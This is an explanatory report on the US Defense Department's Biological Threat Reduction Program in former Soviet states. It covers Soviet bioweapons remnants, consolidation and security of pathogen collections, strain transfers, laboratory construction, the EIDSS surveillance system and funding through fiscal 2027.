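# The US Biological Threat Reduction Program in the Former Soviet States

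## What the programme is and why it began

The Biological Threat Reduction Program (BTRP) is a US Department of Defense programme that helps other countries guard dangerous microbes and detect disease outbreaks. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the department's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, runs it. BTRP is the biological part of Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), a wider effort that Congress launched in 1991 to secure or destroy the collapsing Soviet Union's weapons of mass destruction. CTR is also called Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators behind the law. BTRP was called the Cooperative Biological Engagement Program for some years. Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War.

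The programme started in Russia and spread to Kazakhstan, Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan and, later, Armenia. It focuses there mainly on especially dangerous pathogens, such as the microbes that cause plague, anthrax or tularemia. Governments keep these pathogens under special controls because they could cause severe outbreaks or be used as weapons.

### What the Soviet Union left behind

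The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly built the world's largest offensive biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, gives two reasons why the programme stayed hidden. Equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and the Convention has no provisions for checking that its members comply. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and promised to end it.

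Estimates of the Soviet biological weapons programme's size differ. The National Research Council's *Security Context for the Biological Threat Reduction Program* (2007) gives 30,000 to 40,000 specialists in up to 40 facilities, able to make hundreds of tons of material a year for filling weapons, especially anthrax. A former deputy chief of Biopreparat told GAO that about 50 institutes had employed 60,000 people. Part of the gap may arise because one figure covers specialists and the other all personnel. Most of the facilities were in Russia, but there was a large anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and the military had tested and stored anthrax on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea.

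The Soviet Union also left a civilian anti-plague system, whose institutes and field stations tracked plague and other dangerous diseases across the country and kept live strains of them. The stations had some part in the weapons effort too. According to the National Research Council, they supported research on local disease agents that were of interest to both public health and weapons developers. After 1991 the stations continued their civilian work, which made them a harder problem than a weapons plant that a government could demolish. Governments still needed them to watch for plague, and their diagnosis and research required live cultures, which a thief could also use as starting material for a weapon.

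GAO also reported that as many as 15,000 underpaid scientists and researchers posed a risk: about 5,000 senior weapons scientists and another 10,000 staff with relevant skills. The breakdown is an informed guess from one senior official of the International Science and Technology Center, the Moscow body that paid grants to such scientists. The auditors' visits in December 1999 gave it some support. At six Russian institutes, managers said they had lost as much as half of their workforce but had let support staff go first to keep the senior scientists. US officials also told the auditors that Iran and other countries had stepped up their efforts to acquire expertise and materials since 1997.

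### From the 1991 law to the first biological projects

The Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of November 1991 was, as its title suggests, aimed mainly at nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia addressed biological weapons later, in the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992, under which each side's experts were to visit the others' sites. US and British teams visited four Biopreparat facilities and a Russian team made return visits, but the talks on opening military laboratories dragged on for months and then collapsed.

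Paid scientific work took the place of inspection. The Moscow science centre began funding projects in 1994, when many Biopreparat staff were no longer receiving salaries. It paid grants tax-free, as the United States and other donors insisted, so that the Russian government could not keep a portion. According to GAO, the United States spent about $20 million on such biological projects from 1994 to 1999. The money reached more than 2,200 former weapons personnel, over 745 of them senior scientists, and gave outsiders some access to more than 30 of about 50 non-military institutes.

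BTRP itself began at the end of that period. A 1997 National Research Council study, *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, made the case for eight pilot projects in Russia, which became the programme's first stage. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency opened in October 1998 and took over CTR.

*The History of Cooperative Threat Reduction (1991-2018)* (2020), a National Academies study, concluded that scientist-to-scientist work had reduced the risk of proliferation where negotiation and inspection had failed. BTRP was the study's sole sponsor. The conclusion holds better for Biopreparat than for the military. As of 2007, the Russian defence ministry's main laboratories, at Sergiev Posad, Yekaterinburg and Kirov, had still shown no interest in taking part. GAO had warned in 2000 that grants could preserve or even improve weapons skills, and that no safeguard at the civilian institutes would stop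 a scientist from later using those skills at a closed military institute.

Outside Russia the work started country by country, and the simplest way to date it is by the agreements that opened it:

- **Kazakhstan:** dismantling at Stepnogorsk was under way by the late 1990s; an agreement of December 2004 extended cooperation to pathogens and disease detection.
- **Uzbekistan:** October 2001, beginning with Vozrozhdeniye Island.
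- **Georgia:** December 2002.
- **Azerbaijan:** 2005.
- **Ukraine:** August 2005.
- **Armenia:** after 2007. The National Research Council's list of partner countries from that year does not include it.

Moscow let its own CTR agreement lapse in June 2013, and the biological work in Russia ended.

### Removing the remnants of the weapons programme

In the programme's first project outside Russia, the Department of Defense paid to dismantle the plant at Stepnogorsk, which GAO described as the world's largest anthrax production facility.

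The Soviet military had buried anthrax in pits beside its open-air testing ground on Vozrozhdeniye Island, which Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan share. In 2002 a US-funded team treated the pits with bleach to kill the spores. The National Research Council's *Achievements of the Biological Threat Reduction Program* (2007) puts the quantity destroyed at 150 tons. A third project removed equipment from Biokombinat, a plant in Georgia that could have produced animal viruses.

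The National Research Council found that these projects ran late and were expensive, but they had a clear end point. By 2007 its committee knew of no other production, storage or testing site in the former Soviet Union where BTRP should do similar work. Russia had converted plants at Omutninsk, Berdsk and Pokrov itself or through privatisation, and BTRP could not get access to any that remained under military control. From then on, nearly all of the programme's work concerned facilities that would stay open.

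### How a country project is set up

The programme operates under two layers of agreement. An umbrella agreement between the US and the recipient government sets the general terms for all CTR aid. An implementing agreement, usually between the Department of Defense and a particular ministry, covers one kind of work. Ukraine signed its umbrella agreement in October 1993, when the aid concerned nuclear missiles, and its Ministry of Health signed the biological agreement in August 2005. In Georgia, the partner was the Ministry of Defence instead.

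The most important terms in practice cover access, tax and liability. Ukraine's umbrella agreement is typical. It gives US officials the right to examine how the recipient uses the equipment and services they provide. It exempts the aid from Ukrainian taxes and customs duties, for much the same reason that the Moscow science centre paid its grants tax-free. It also leaves Ukraine with most of the legal risk of an accident, because Ukraine cannot sue the United States, its staff or its contractors over damage or injury caused by the work, except for claims under a contract.

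Russia never signed a biological implementing agreement with the Department of Defense, which restricted what BTRP could do there. The programme could still fund research through the science centre, but its biosafety and biosecurity work was limited to upgrades at selected former weapons institutes. In the other countries it could build national laboratories and reporting networks.

Once the agreements are in place, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency hires a private company, called an "integrating contractor", to manage design, construction, equipment and training. The American engineering firm Black & Veatch filled this role in Ukraine from 2008. Contractors brought speed and engineering skill, but the National Research Council complained that those hurrying to install American security systems did not always appreciate how long Soviet staff had been guarding virulent strains. CTR offices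 in US embassies handle the day-to-day relationship.

### The three lines of work

Biosafety and biosecurity come first in most countries. A laboratory needs both biosafety, which protects people from accidents with pathogens, and biosecurity, which protects pathogens from theft and misuse. Biosafety level 2 is the containment standard for work with microbes of moderate risk. Level 3 adds controlled airflow and tighter access for microbes that can cause serious disease through the air. This line of work also includes pathogen consolidation, which means moving dangerous strains from many sites into one or a few guarded national stores.

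Disease surveillance is the routine collection, testing and reporting of cases in people and animals to detect outbreaks early. BTRP's model puts a central reference laboratory at the top of a national network. That laboratory confirms diagnoses made elsewhere and usually holds the national pathogen store. The best-known example is the Lugar Center in Georgia. Each laboratory eventually reaches handover, when the host government takes on its ownership, operation and running costs, though not necessarily all on the same date.

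In joint research projects, local and American scientists study diseases found in the region. A senior Russian scientist told the National Research Council that up to 70 per cent of BTRP's research money went on infrastructure, equipment, supplies and security. Georgia's deputy health minister said in March 2007 that eight per cent of the country's biology researchers were working on BTRP activities.

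The security benefit of joint research is less obvious than that of a fence. Counting a laboratory's fermenters does not show an inspector what the staff intend to do with them, and the National Research Council argued that people who work together for years are better placed to find out. The argument is plausible, but the benefit is very hard to measure. The committee also accepted that someone might misuse the improved laboratories and skills, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk in the countries where BTRP was active.

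### The money

From fiscal year 1998 to fiscal year 2007, BTRP cost the United States more than $430 million. (The US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the preceding calendar year.) The National Research Council divided the spending into four categories. By far the largest covered biosafety, biosecurity and the surveillance network, and the other three were eliminating weapons infrastructure, joint research, and administration. Administration included $81.9 million in costs that served all the countries, which the council left out of its country-by-country figures. More than half of the administration money went on a contractor-led support centre and on shipping materials and equipment that needed careful handling.

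At that stage biology was a small part of CTR, which had cost nearly $7 billion in its first 15 years. It has since become the largest part. CTR as a whole received $282.8 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026). For the division of that sum, the best guide is the House Armed Services Committee's *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act*, a draft bill of June 2025 that followed the administration's request:

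| CTR line, fiscal 2026 | Amount in draft bill (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Biological threat reduction | 160.4 |
| Proliferation prevention | 36.9 |
| Global nuclear security | 30.6 |
| Assessments and administration | 29.9 |
| Chemical security and elimination | 18.6 |
| Delivery system threat reduction | 6.3 |

Biology's share is 57 per cent. The enacted total equals the draft total, so the final biological figure was probably $160 million or close to it.

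For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $221.3 million for CTR, a cut of 22 per cent. The Department of War attributed the cut to new strategic priorities and a wish for allies to carry more of the burden. It gave only a total for CTR, with no separate figure for the biological programme. If that programme kept its 57 per cent share, it would get about $126 million, but the department doesn't have to spread the cut evenly.

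Congress has shown little sign of resisting. The House and Senate armed services committees both authorised the $221 million requested, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) and *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. A Senate vote to take up the companion bill had failed eight days earlier, and neither bill had become law by 24 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Even if enacted, an authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress must provide the money through a separate appropriation.

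The cutbacks had begun before that request. In 2025 the Trump administration reviewed US foreign assistance, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) describes CTR as being reshaped to fit the review. It attributes a significant fall in the agency's costs to reductions in grants and a "refocus" of certain CTR programmes. The agency did not break down the fall by country, so the effect on the former Soviet states is unclear. BTRP still had 25 partner nations in Europe, the Middle East, Central Asia, Africa and the Indo-Pacific. The two biological projects the agency highlighted for the year were in Thailand and Indonesia.

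## Securing the pathogen collections

BTRP first finds out which laboratories in a partner country keep dangerous strains. It then adds guards and locks, lists the strains, moves them to a national store and destroys duplicates. The steps often overlap, because a laboratory may need a better lock years before its ministry agrees to give up the strains.

### From the search to the national store

The search for pathogen collections was bigger than US officials had expected. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reported that the Soviet weapons complex was more extensive than most analysts had realised, and that projects at some institutes had helped in gaining access to others. The anti-plague system had 88 sites of its own, according to Government Executive's *Defense Department helps secure former Soviet 'antiplague' sites* (2005). Kathleen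 Vogel wrote in *Pathogen Proliferation* (2000) that some private companies spun off from weapons institutes had also kept or acquired stocks of pathogens to sell.

Security at many of these institutes was poor. One US official told Vogel of 2,000 refrigerated samples of plague, anthrax and tularemia kept behind a wooden door with a simple lock and no armed guard. At another institute, in the winter of 1999, the guards had to stop electricity company staff from cutting off the power over an unpaid bill. A power cut can ruin frozen samples and shut down the containment systems that protect laboratory workers.

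The first upgrades were fences, sensors, cameras and vetting for security staff. At Vector and Obolensk, two large research centres in Russia, Vogel put the cost at $1 million to $1.5 million per site. A later phase, to track the microbes themselves, would cost up to $3 million per site.

To list the strains, BTRP replaced paper records with the Pathogen Asset Control System, an electronic database for recording strains and controlling who can use them. Russian rules required numbered, bound and sealed logbooks, though institutes did not always follow them. Laboratories in Kazakhstan kept their inventories in pencil.

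The programme aimed to leave no more than three storage sites in each country, according to Government Executive's *Defense agency's effort to secure Soviet pathogens grows*. Staff from regional stations went to old laboratories, packed the strains and shipped them to a central reference laboratory, where workers had to pass background checks. By 2006 BTRP and its partners had set up 11 institutes to receive strains in Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan. That total is consistent with the limit of three per country, but it doesn't show how many old collections closed.

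Destroying surplus strains is the cheapest option in the long run, since every extra collection needs its own guards and containment. But Vogel expected institutes to resist, because the collections belonged to different ministries in different countries, and scientists had little reason to give up strains if they had no other research to move to. She suggested paying them to work on less dangerous organisms. Destruction was feasible, since the Stepnogorsk weapons plant in Kazakhstan had destroyed its own collection without waiting for an agreement.

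The last step has no end date, because laboratories keep finding new strains and somebody has to keep the list current. BTRP now scores its partners on the whole process, as Kharaishvili, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Global Health Security Capacity and Capability Measurement Framework*, explain:

| Score | What the country has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Has not considered consolidation and has no credible record of its collections |
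| 2 | Has recorded its collections and accepts consolidation in principle |
| 3 | Has started to consolidate and keeps accurate inventories |
| 4 | Has cut its collections to an acceptable minimum and monitors the risks |
| 5 | Promotes consolidation among its neighbours |

The scale gives no number for the "acceptable minimum", so two countries with the same score could have different numbers of stores.

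### Why microbes are hard to account for

A nuclear plant can weigh its plutonium and investigate any shortfall, but weighing is little use with microbes because a thief can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample and leave the original vial in place. Microbes also give off no radiation for a detector at the gate to pick up. In Vogel's account, control is weakest after a strain leaves the store and enters a laboratory's working stock, where staff grow new cultures from it. Infected research animals also need counting and guarding because they carry the microbe.

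An electronic list can show that a vial is missing or that someone took it out on a certain day, but it can't show whether that person grew an extra culture.

Employees are best placed to steal pathogens. In 1984 a Soviet military scientist transferring from a closed institute in Sverdlovsk to Obolensk stole an antibiotic-resistant strain of tularemia to continue his research and advance his career. American laboratories have had losses too. In the late 1980s the US Army's infectious disease institute reported that 2.5 litres of chikungunya virus had disappeared from a high-security store, and nobody established what had happened to it. Vogel also cites a survey of bioterrorism cases, which found that the perpetrators had stolen their microbes from research or medical laboratories in nearly 17 per cent of cases. Almost all of those thefts involved people with legitimate access.

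Fences do little to stop insiders. Background checks and a rule that nobody may enter the pathogen store alone help more. Russian regulations already included that rule, and the Department of Defense introduced it at the laboratories it assisted in Kazakhstan.

Vogel argues, in reply to sceptics, that microbes found in nature still need guarding in collections because a virulent strain is hard to find, grow and purify. She points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released anthrax in Tokyo and killed nobody, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Fieldwork in Azerbaijan supports her, although plague is endemic to about 35 per cent of the country, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Anti-plague System of Azerbaijan*. In 2003 the oil company BP paid anti-plague specialists to survey 12,000 square kilometres along a pipeline route. In 50 days they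 examined more than 1,495 rodents and 8,376 fleas, and found no plague. The disease had been quiet there since 1987, so a search during an outbreak might well go differently. Still, stealing a strain from a collection avoids the work of finding and purifying one, and some Soviet collections also contained engineered strains that do not exist in nature.

### Trading live cultures for faster tests

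BTRP designed the Threat Agent Detection and Response project (TADR) so that field stations would no longer need live strains to diagnose disease. The traditional method is to grow bacteria from a patient or animal and compare them with known strains. Newer tests detect the microbe's genetic material or the body's response to it, and a station can run them without keeping live cultures.

TADR organised this work on three levels. Local doctors and vets learned to recognise suspicious cases. Regional stations investigated them and sent samples to the central reference laboratory, which could send a response team. An electronic reporting system connected the levels. The stations would get quicker answers in return for giving up their cultures.

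The National Research Council doubted in 2007 that stations could do without live cultures. It also criticised BTRP for sending every strain of certain pathogens, virulent or not, to central stores. This criticism seems fair, since a harmless strain can be useful for checking a test and is of little value to a thief. The council wanted experienced researchers, as well as biosafety experts, to help decide what the stations should keep. The new tests also depend on a steady supply of chemicals, and a station that runs out has to go back to growing bacteria.

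### Azerbaijan, step by step

Azerbaijan had nine anti-plague facilities in 2004: a central station in Baku, six field stations and two seasonal laboratories. Staff from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research group in California, visited them that March. The Baku station was in reasonable repair, but conditions at the field stations were "truly appalling". None of the field stations had a back-up generator, and refugees from the war with Armenia were living in buildings at three of them. The wooden floor of the 1908 building at Lenkoran collapsed during the visit.

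The United States and Azerbaijan signed their biological agreement in 2005, one in Baku on 6 May and the other in Washington on 6 June (United Nations, *No. 51543. United States of America and Azerbaijan*, 2020), so sources date it to either month. Work under the programme began in 2007, and BTRP went on to build or renovate 12 laboratories. *Toward the Development of a Sustainable Scientific Research Culture in Azerbaijan (2011–2015)* (Aliyeva, Flanagan and colleagues, 2016) lists three national laboratories in Baku (for human health, animal health and the military), four regional anti-plague laboratories and five regional veterinary laboratories.

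A comparison of the two lists shows that the Baku anti-plague station and four of the field stations (Imishly, Khachmaz, Lenkoran and Shamkir) joined the new network. The field stations at Julfa and Mingechaur did not, and neither did the two seasonal laboratories, which were already unusable in 2004. The anti-plague part of the network therefore shrank from nine sites to five in about a decade. All five test for dangerous pathogens, but fewer may store them. There appears to be no public count of the strains moved from the regions to Baku.

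Even with the new laboratories, scientists outside the capital still grew live bacteria. Aliyeva and colleagues describe regional laboratories that use bacteriological methods, which involve growing the microbe, alongside the newer tests. One BTRP-approved research project was to isolate *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes brucellosis, from the milk of farm animals. A regional laboratory that has sent all its old strains to Baku can therefore acquire a new one after the next outbreak.

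### How far the other countries got

Georgia seems to have come closest to keeping its pathogens in a single store. In 2005 Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, said that all the country's dangerous specimens would move to a new central laboratory. *Biosafety and biosecurity as essential pillars of international health security* (Bakanidze, Imnadze and Perkins, 2010) reports that by 2010 the national collection was at Georgia's National Center for Disease Control, which grew out of the old plague station. The pathogen store is now part of the Lugar Center, the disease control centre's laboratory. *Lugar Center in Service of Public Health in Georgia* (Chanturia) reports that the building also has high-containment space for the agriculture ministry's laboratory and the Eliava Institute, a research institute that had been due for its own security upgrade in 2000.

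By 2000 the United States was paying for security at two institutes in Kazakhstan, the anti-plague institute in Almaty and an agricultural institute in Otar, whose director said it had more than 200 strains of dangerous animal pathogens. The Almaty collection contains over 2,000 highly dangerous strains, including 71 of anthrax, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *M. Aikimbayev Kazakh Scientific Center of Quarantine and Zoonotic Diseases*. BTRP later funded a central reference laboratory for the country.

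Ukraine's strains were spread across several health laboratories when it signed its agreement in August 2005. One was the Central Sanitary and Epidemiological Station in Kyiv, which kept the microbes that cause anthrax, tularemia and cholera and had been paying its scientists about $100 a month. A year later, US officials counted Ukraine among the countries with a central laboratory for consolidating strains. Because the agreement was so recent, they probably meant mainly that a building had been chosen, rather than that strains had been moved there.

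Uzbekistan also had at least one such laboratory by 2006, but in 2007 the National Research Council described the wider TADR network there as taking its initial steps. Armenia was furthest behind, as its programme started only after 2007.

### Copies for the United States

The Department of Defense wanted copies of the strains as well as better protection for the originals. According to the National Research Council, the department required one-way transfers of strains to the United States in its agreements with partner governments.

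The copies gave American scientists a chance to study strains from regions they had rarely been able to enter, and to develop tests and treatments for them. The copies could also help investigators trace the source of a future attack. In exchange, the partner got security equipment, training and joint research, and a copy abroad would survive an accident at home. But the partner got no American strains, and a military department was asking for microbes that can be used as weapons. The Council called the transfers controversial and said they raised questions about BTRP's purpose and delayed projects.

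The best-documented transfer is from Azerbaijan. The *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2005), published by Senator Richard Lugar's office, states that a US military aircraft carried 124 samples of 62 strains, including those that cause plague, anthrax and cholera, from Baku to the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology in Washington on 2 September 2005. Lugar had settled the arrangement with President Ilham Aliyev two days earlier. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives the same figures, but its wording is so similar that it probably relied on Lugar's office. The National Research Council separately confirms that the Department of Defense received strains from Azerbaijan, but does not give a number. The transfer therefore almost certainly took place, but the exact figures may rest on a single source. It is unclear whether Azerbaijan kept samples of all 62 strains.

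Georgia also sent strains. The US Department of Agriculture bought collections of plant pathogens from an institute in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, that had worked on anti-crop weapons, and samples went to a high-containment greenhouse at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The Council warned in 2007 that the United States could not count on further transfers, especially from countries other than Georgia and Azerbaijan. It proposed letting partners offer joint study in their own laboratories instead, with the genetic sequences published. That would meet many scientific needs, although testing a drug or vaccine still requires the live microbe.

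### How consolidation can fail

An incomplete list is the hardest failure to detect, because checking the records cannot reveal the loss of a strain that nobody recorded. Sonia Ben Ouagrham, who co-wrote a study of the anti-plague system, said in 2005 that she and her colleagues had found no evidence of proliferation from its sites since the Soviet collapse. She added that poor records and security made good information hard to get, and that the sites may have wanted to avoid bad publicity. Her finding is therefore only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

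Some sites were out of reach. Azerbaijan's nine facilities did not include the field station at Gadrut, in Nagorno-Karabakh, which neither the Azerbaijani nor the Armenian government controlled in 2004. A railway anti-plague station under the communications ministry, which was still testing samples for cholera, was also not among the nine. Warning signs at other sites include an inventory that does not change after an outbreak and a station that keeps confirming cases by culture but never sends a strain to the capital.

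Pathogens are easier to guard in one store than in a dozen, but a single dishonest employee, long power cut or missile could then affect the whole national collection.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made that danger immediate. In March 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) told Reuters that it had strongly recommended that Ukraine's health ministry and other responsible bodies destroy high-threat pathogens to prevent accidental spills. Destroying the pathogens removes the risk that shelling or a power failure will release them, but the laboratories lose strains they use for diagnosis and research. The WHO did not say when it had given the advice or which pathogens it meant, and it did not answer when Reuters asked whether Ukraine had followed the advice. To judge the result, an outsider would need a list of what each laboratory held before the invasion and a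 record of what its staff destroyed.

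## Building laboratories and disease surveillance

TADR, the network meant to let field stations diagnose disease without live cultures, is easiest to understand by following a single suspected case.

### One anthrax case, from clinic to capital

Suppose a farmer in Azerbaijan comes to a district clinic with a dark sore on one hand, a few days after slaughtering a sick cow. Anthrax infects both people and livestock, so the case concerns two ministries from the start.

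The doctor has only the symptoms and the farmer's account to go on, so BTRP's training includes recognising such infections by eye. The doctor takes a sample from the sore and reports a suspected case without waiting for a result. The report goes into the Electronic Integrated Disease Surveillance System (EIDSS), which also takes reports from vets. Aliyeva and Salimov (2009) explain in *The Electronic Integrated Disease Surveillance System (EIDSS) for veterinary and public health* that the system records who the patient is and where the case occurred. In Georgia, which uses the same software, notifications come from 72 municipal health centres, according to Kasradze, Zakhashvili and colleagues.

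The farmer's sample then goes to one of four regional anti-plague laboratories, and a sample from the cow goes to one of five regional veterinary laboratories. According to Aliyeva and colleagues, staff there grow the microbe, run the newer molecular and immunological tests, and enter the results in EIDSS. Meanwhile, epidemiologists look for other cases by finding out who else handled the meat.

Of the central laboratories in Baku, the Republican Anti-Plague Station confirms the farmer's diagnosis and the Republican Veterinary Laboratory confirms the cow's. BTRP's design also calls for a central laboratory to support a mobile team that can travel to an outbreak. Any strain the laboratory's staff grow goes into the national store.

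The Electronic Integrated Disease Surveillance System (EIDSS) combines the first notification, the investigation and the laboratory result in one record, so an official in the capital can see a suspected case before it is confirmed. Under the original plan, the data would also go automatically to American specialists through a repository in the United States. A single farm case would not normally be reported to the World Health Organization, whose binding rules on outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, focus on events that could become international emergencies.

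### Level 2 or level 3

Most laboratories in the network operate at biosafety level 2, including all 12 that BTRP built or renovated in Azerbaijan, even the national ones in Baku. BTRP has generally reserved level 3 for central laboratories. In Georgia, it planned in 2007 to build only the two pathogen stores (one human, one veterinary) and a small adjoining suite to level 3. Kazakhstan's central laboratory has level 3 rooms, a separate level 3 area for infected animals, and level 2 rooms.

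The National Research Council's *Future of the Biological Threat Reduction Program* (2007) put the cost of each central laboratory at $60 million, plus at least $5 million a year to run it. Level 3 containment accounted for a large part of both sums. The council doubted that every country would use level 3 laboratories often enough to justify the expense and warned of "white elephants". It also worried that an irresponsible future government might take over and misuse a level 3 laboratory, though it acknowledged the counter-argument that a determined government could do dangerous work in a less safe building.

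The evidence gives more support to the objection about cost. Kazakhstan's central laboratory cost $102 million, according to *Building Scientific Capability and Reducing Biological Threats* (Yeh, Tabynov and colleagues, 2021). That is 70 per cent above the 2007 estimate, although a decade of inflation explains some of the difference. Azerbaijan's network also suggests that a country can confirm most diagnoses at biosafety level 2. Level 3 matters more for research that involves growing airborne microbes or infecting animals.

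### Sharing laboratories between countries and ministries

The council suggested that several countries might share one level 3 laboratory. This would save money, but samples would have to cross borders, and Kazakhstan largely forbids exporting them, even for research. BTRP built national laboratories instead, but it has since adopted part of the idea. To get the top score on its five-point scale for pathogen consolidation, a country must now support shared reference laboratories so that the region needs fewer containment laboratories.

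A country can build one central laboratory for both human and animal disease or a separate one for each. Azerbaijan's two ministries have separate laboratories. In Kazakhstan, the health ministry's centre for dangerous infections runs a single building under an agreement with the ministries of agriculture and of education and science. A shared building spreads the cost of containment and makes it easier to compare strains from people and animals, but it requires cooperation between ministries that may never have worked together. As late as 2012, the Pentagon official Madelyn Creedon said that countries like Kazakhstan still had to decide whether to combine human and veterinary pathogens (Pellerin, 2012).

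Separate laboratories can still share software, and health and agriculture staff in both Georgia and Azerbaijan enter their cases in EIDSS. *Practical Gains from Access to an Integrated Disease Reporting System* notes that few computer systems anywhere cover both people and animals. But use of the system can differ between ministries. In *One Health Surveillance with Electronic Integrated Disease Surveillance System*, Burdakov, Ukharov and Wahl (2012) reported that EIDSS was running at 150 of 271 planned veterinary sites in Kazakhstan but at only 8 of 23 planned sites for human disease. All three worked for Black & Veatch, the contractor deploying the system, so they had little reason to understate its reach.

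Reporting an animal disease can close a country's export markets, so governments also have a conflict of interest that software cannot remove. Galloway, Petzing and Young (2015), in *Reassessing Biological Threats*, ask how governments should weigh lost exports against public health, but do not answer the question.

### The six countries compared

Official totals are hard to compare because they count different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* (2022) credits BTRP with central laboratories in Azerbaijan, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and with upgrades at 39 "Secured Labs" in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. It does not say how many of the 39 are in each country, and its list of central laboratories leaves out Georgia's Lugar Center.

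| Country | Built, upgraded or supported | Central laboratory | Opening date | Cost | Responsible ministries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Two zonal laboratories (2009–2010) and the central laboratory | Almaty, with level 3 | Validated August 2017 | $102 million for the central laboratory | Health, with agriculture and education and science |
| Georgia | Some of the 39 secured laboratories | Lugar Center, with level 3 | After 2007, when it was under construction | $60 million (2007 estimate) | Health, with space for agriculture |
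| Ukraine | 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites | Yes, according to the Congressional Research Service | Unclear | About $200 million for all work since 2005 | Health and agriculture |
| Azerbaijan | 12 level 2 laboratories | Separate human and veterinary laboratories in Baku | Unclear; work began in 2007 | Unclear | Health, agriculture and defence |
| Armenia | Some of the 39 secured laboratories | None listed | Not applicable | Unclear | Unclear |
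| Uzbekistan | Monitoring stations, under construction in 2007 | Planned in 2007; not on the 2022 list | Unclear | $60 million (2007 estimate) | Unclear |

Some of these entries are uncertain. Yeh and colleagues date the Kazakh laboratory's validation to August 2017 but, in the same article, its commissioning to 2019. In 2007, BTRP expected Azerbaijan's government to pay for its own central laboratory, with only technical help from the United States. The Congressional Research Service credits BTRP with a central laboratory in Azerbaijan, but it is unclear whether this means that project or the renovated laboratories in Baku.

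A Department of Defense fact sheet of 11 March 2022 puts spending in Ukraine since 2005 at "approximately $200 million" and the number of sites at 46. The department repeated the figure of 46 later that year in its *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts*. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Ukraine Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, the sites belong to the health and agriculture ministries, and the defence ministry received three mobile laboratories in addition. Only the March fact sheet gives the cost, and all three documents come from the department that spent the money. The $200 million covers all the programme's work in the country, so the average of about $4.3 million per site is not the cost of building one. Many of the 46 probably received equipment and training rather than a new building.

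### Joint research

A district laboratory may go years without a case of plague, and its staff can lose skills they don't use. Joint research gives them practice. In Azerbaijan, for example, scientists tested ticks, sandflies and mosquitoes for disease, using the sampling and laboratory skills they would need in an outbreak. They also had to report any dangerous pathogen through EIDSS. The National Academies' *Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* lists further aims of joint research: keeping former weapons scientists in peaceful work, making institutes more open, and giving the United States access to local expertise and strains.

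*A Case History in Cooperative Biological Research* (Yeh, Parekh and colleagues, 2019) describes five larger projects in Kazakhstan between 2009 and 2014, each with up to $1 million for staff time, materials and travel. Smaller one-year studies received about $100,000 each for materials but nothing for staff time.

In one of the larger projects, scientists from three Kazakh institutes and five foreign ones looked for diseases that ticks and rodents carry. They found several disease agents in places where nobody had recorded them before. But the Kazakh laboratories could not read the agents' genetic sequences, and the rules did not allow the scientists to send genetic material abroad. The scientists therefore could not properly identify the agents, which made the findings hard to publish. In a smaller parallel study, a team checked whether a genetic test could identify tick species. The team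 collected 2,232 ticks, and the results agreed with identification by eye for the two groups it tested. Yeh and colleagues concluded that some of the small studies achieved more than the large ones because they required less coordination between institutes.

In Azerbaijan, foreign scientists at first wrote the proposals, analysed the results and drafted the papers. In 2011 Bechtel, the American company that had just become BTRP's contractor there, proposed that Azerbaijani scientists lead instead, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency agreed.

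### The criticisms of 2007

The National Research Council supported the network but criticised BTRP for designing TADR with little consultation in the region and without first assessing what each country needed. It also criticised BTRP for paying relatively little attention to fieldwork, the part of surveillance in which people go out to investigate cases.

BTRP has partly addressed these points. It was already writing science plans for each country in 2007, though the council wanted partner governments more involved in them. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015) describes a programme that builds on local capacities and works with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Since 2016, BTRP has scored partner countries using a framework with a separate category for epidemiological investigation.

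The council wanted the network to cover common illnesses as well as especially dangerous pathogens, so that local officials would have a reason to keep using it. BTRP's scoring framework still covers only the dangerous pathogens, on the grounds that other US agencies handle the common ones. This division makes sense for the US government, but a health ministry has to monitor all diseases. *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005) Through Cooperative Bioengagement* (Standley, Sorrell and colleagues, 2015) compared four Western programmes, including BTRP, with the international rules. It found extensive overlap in disease surveillance, but also that the rules require countries to be able to detect all outbreaks, while most of the programmes support work only on priority pathogens. Joint research did not match any of the measures in the rules.

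The council also expected the automatic transfer of unfiltered data to cause many false alarms. The Department of Defense thought the speed was worth it, apparently because American specialists would be there to spot the errors. The council replied that local institutions would eventually have to judge the alarms themselves and should start at once. Every surveillance system must balance missed outbreaks against false alarms, but the council's argument was stronger because a network that depends on analysts in another country is fragile.

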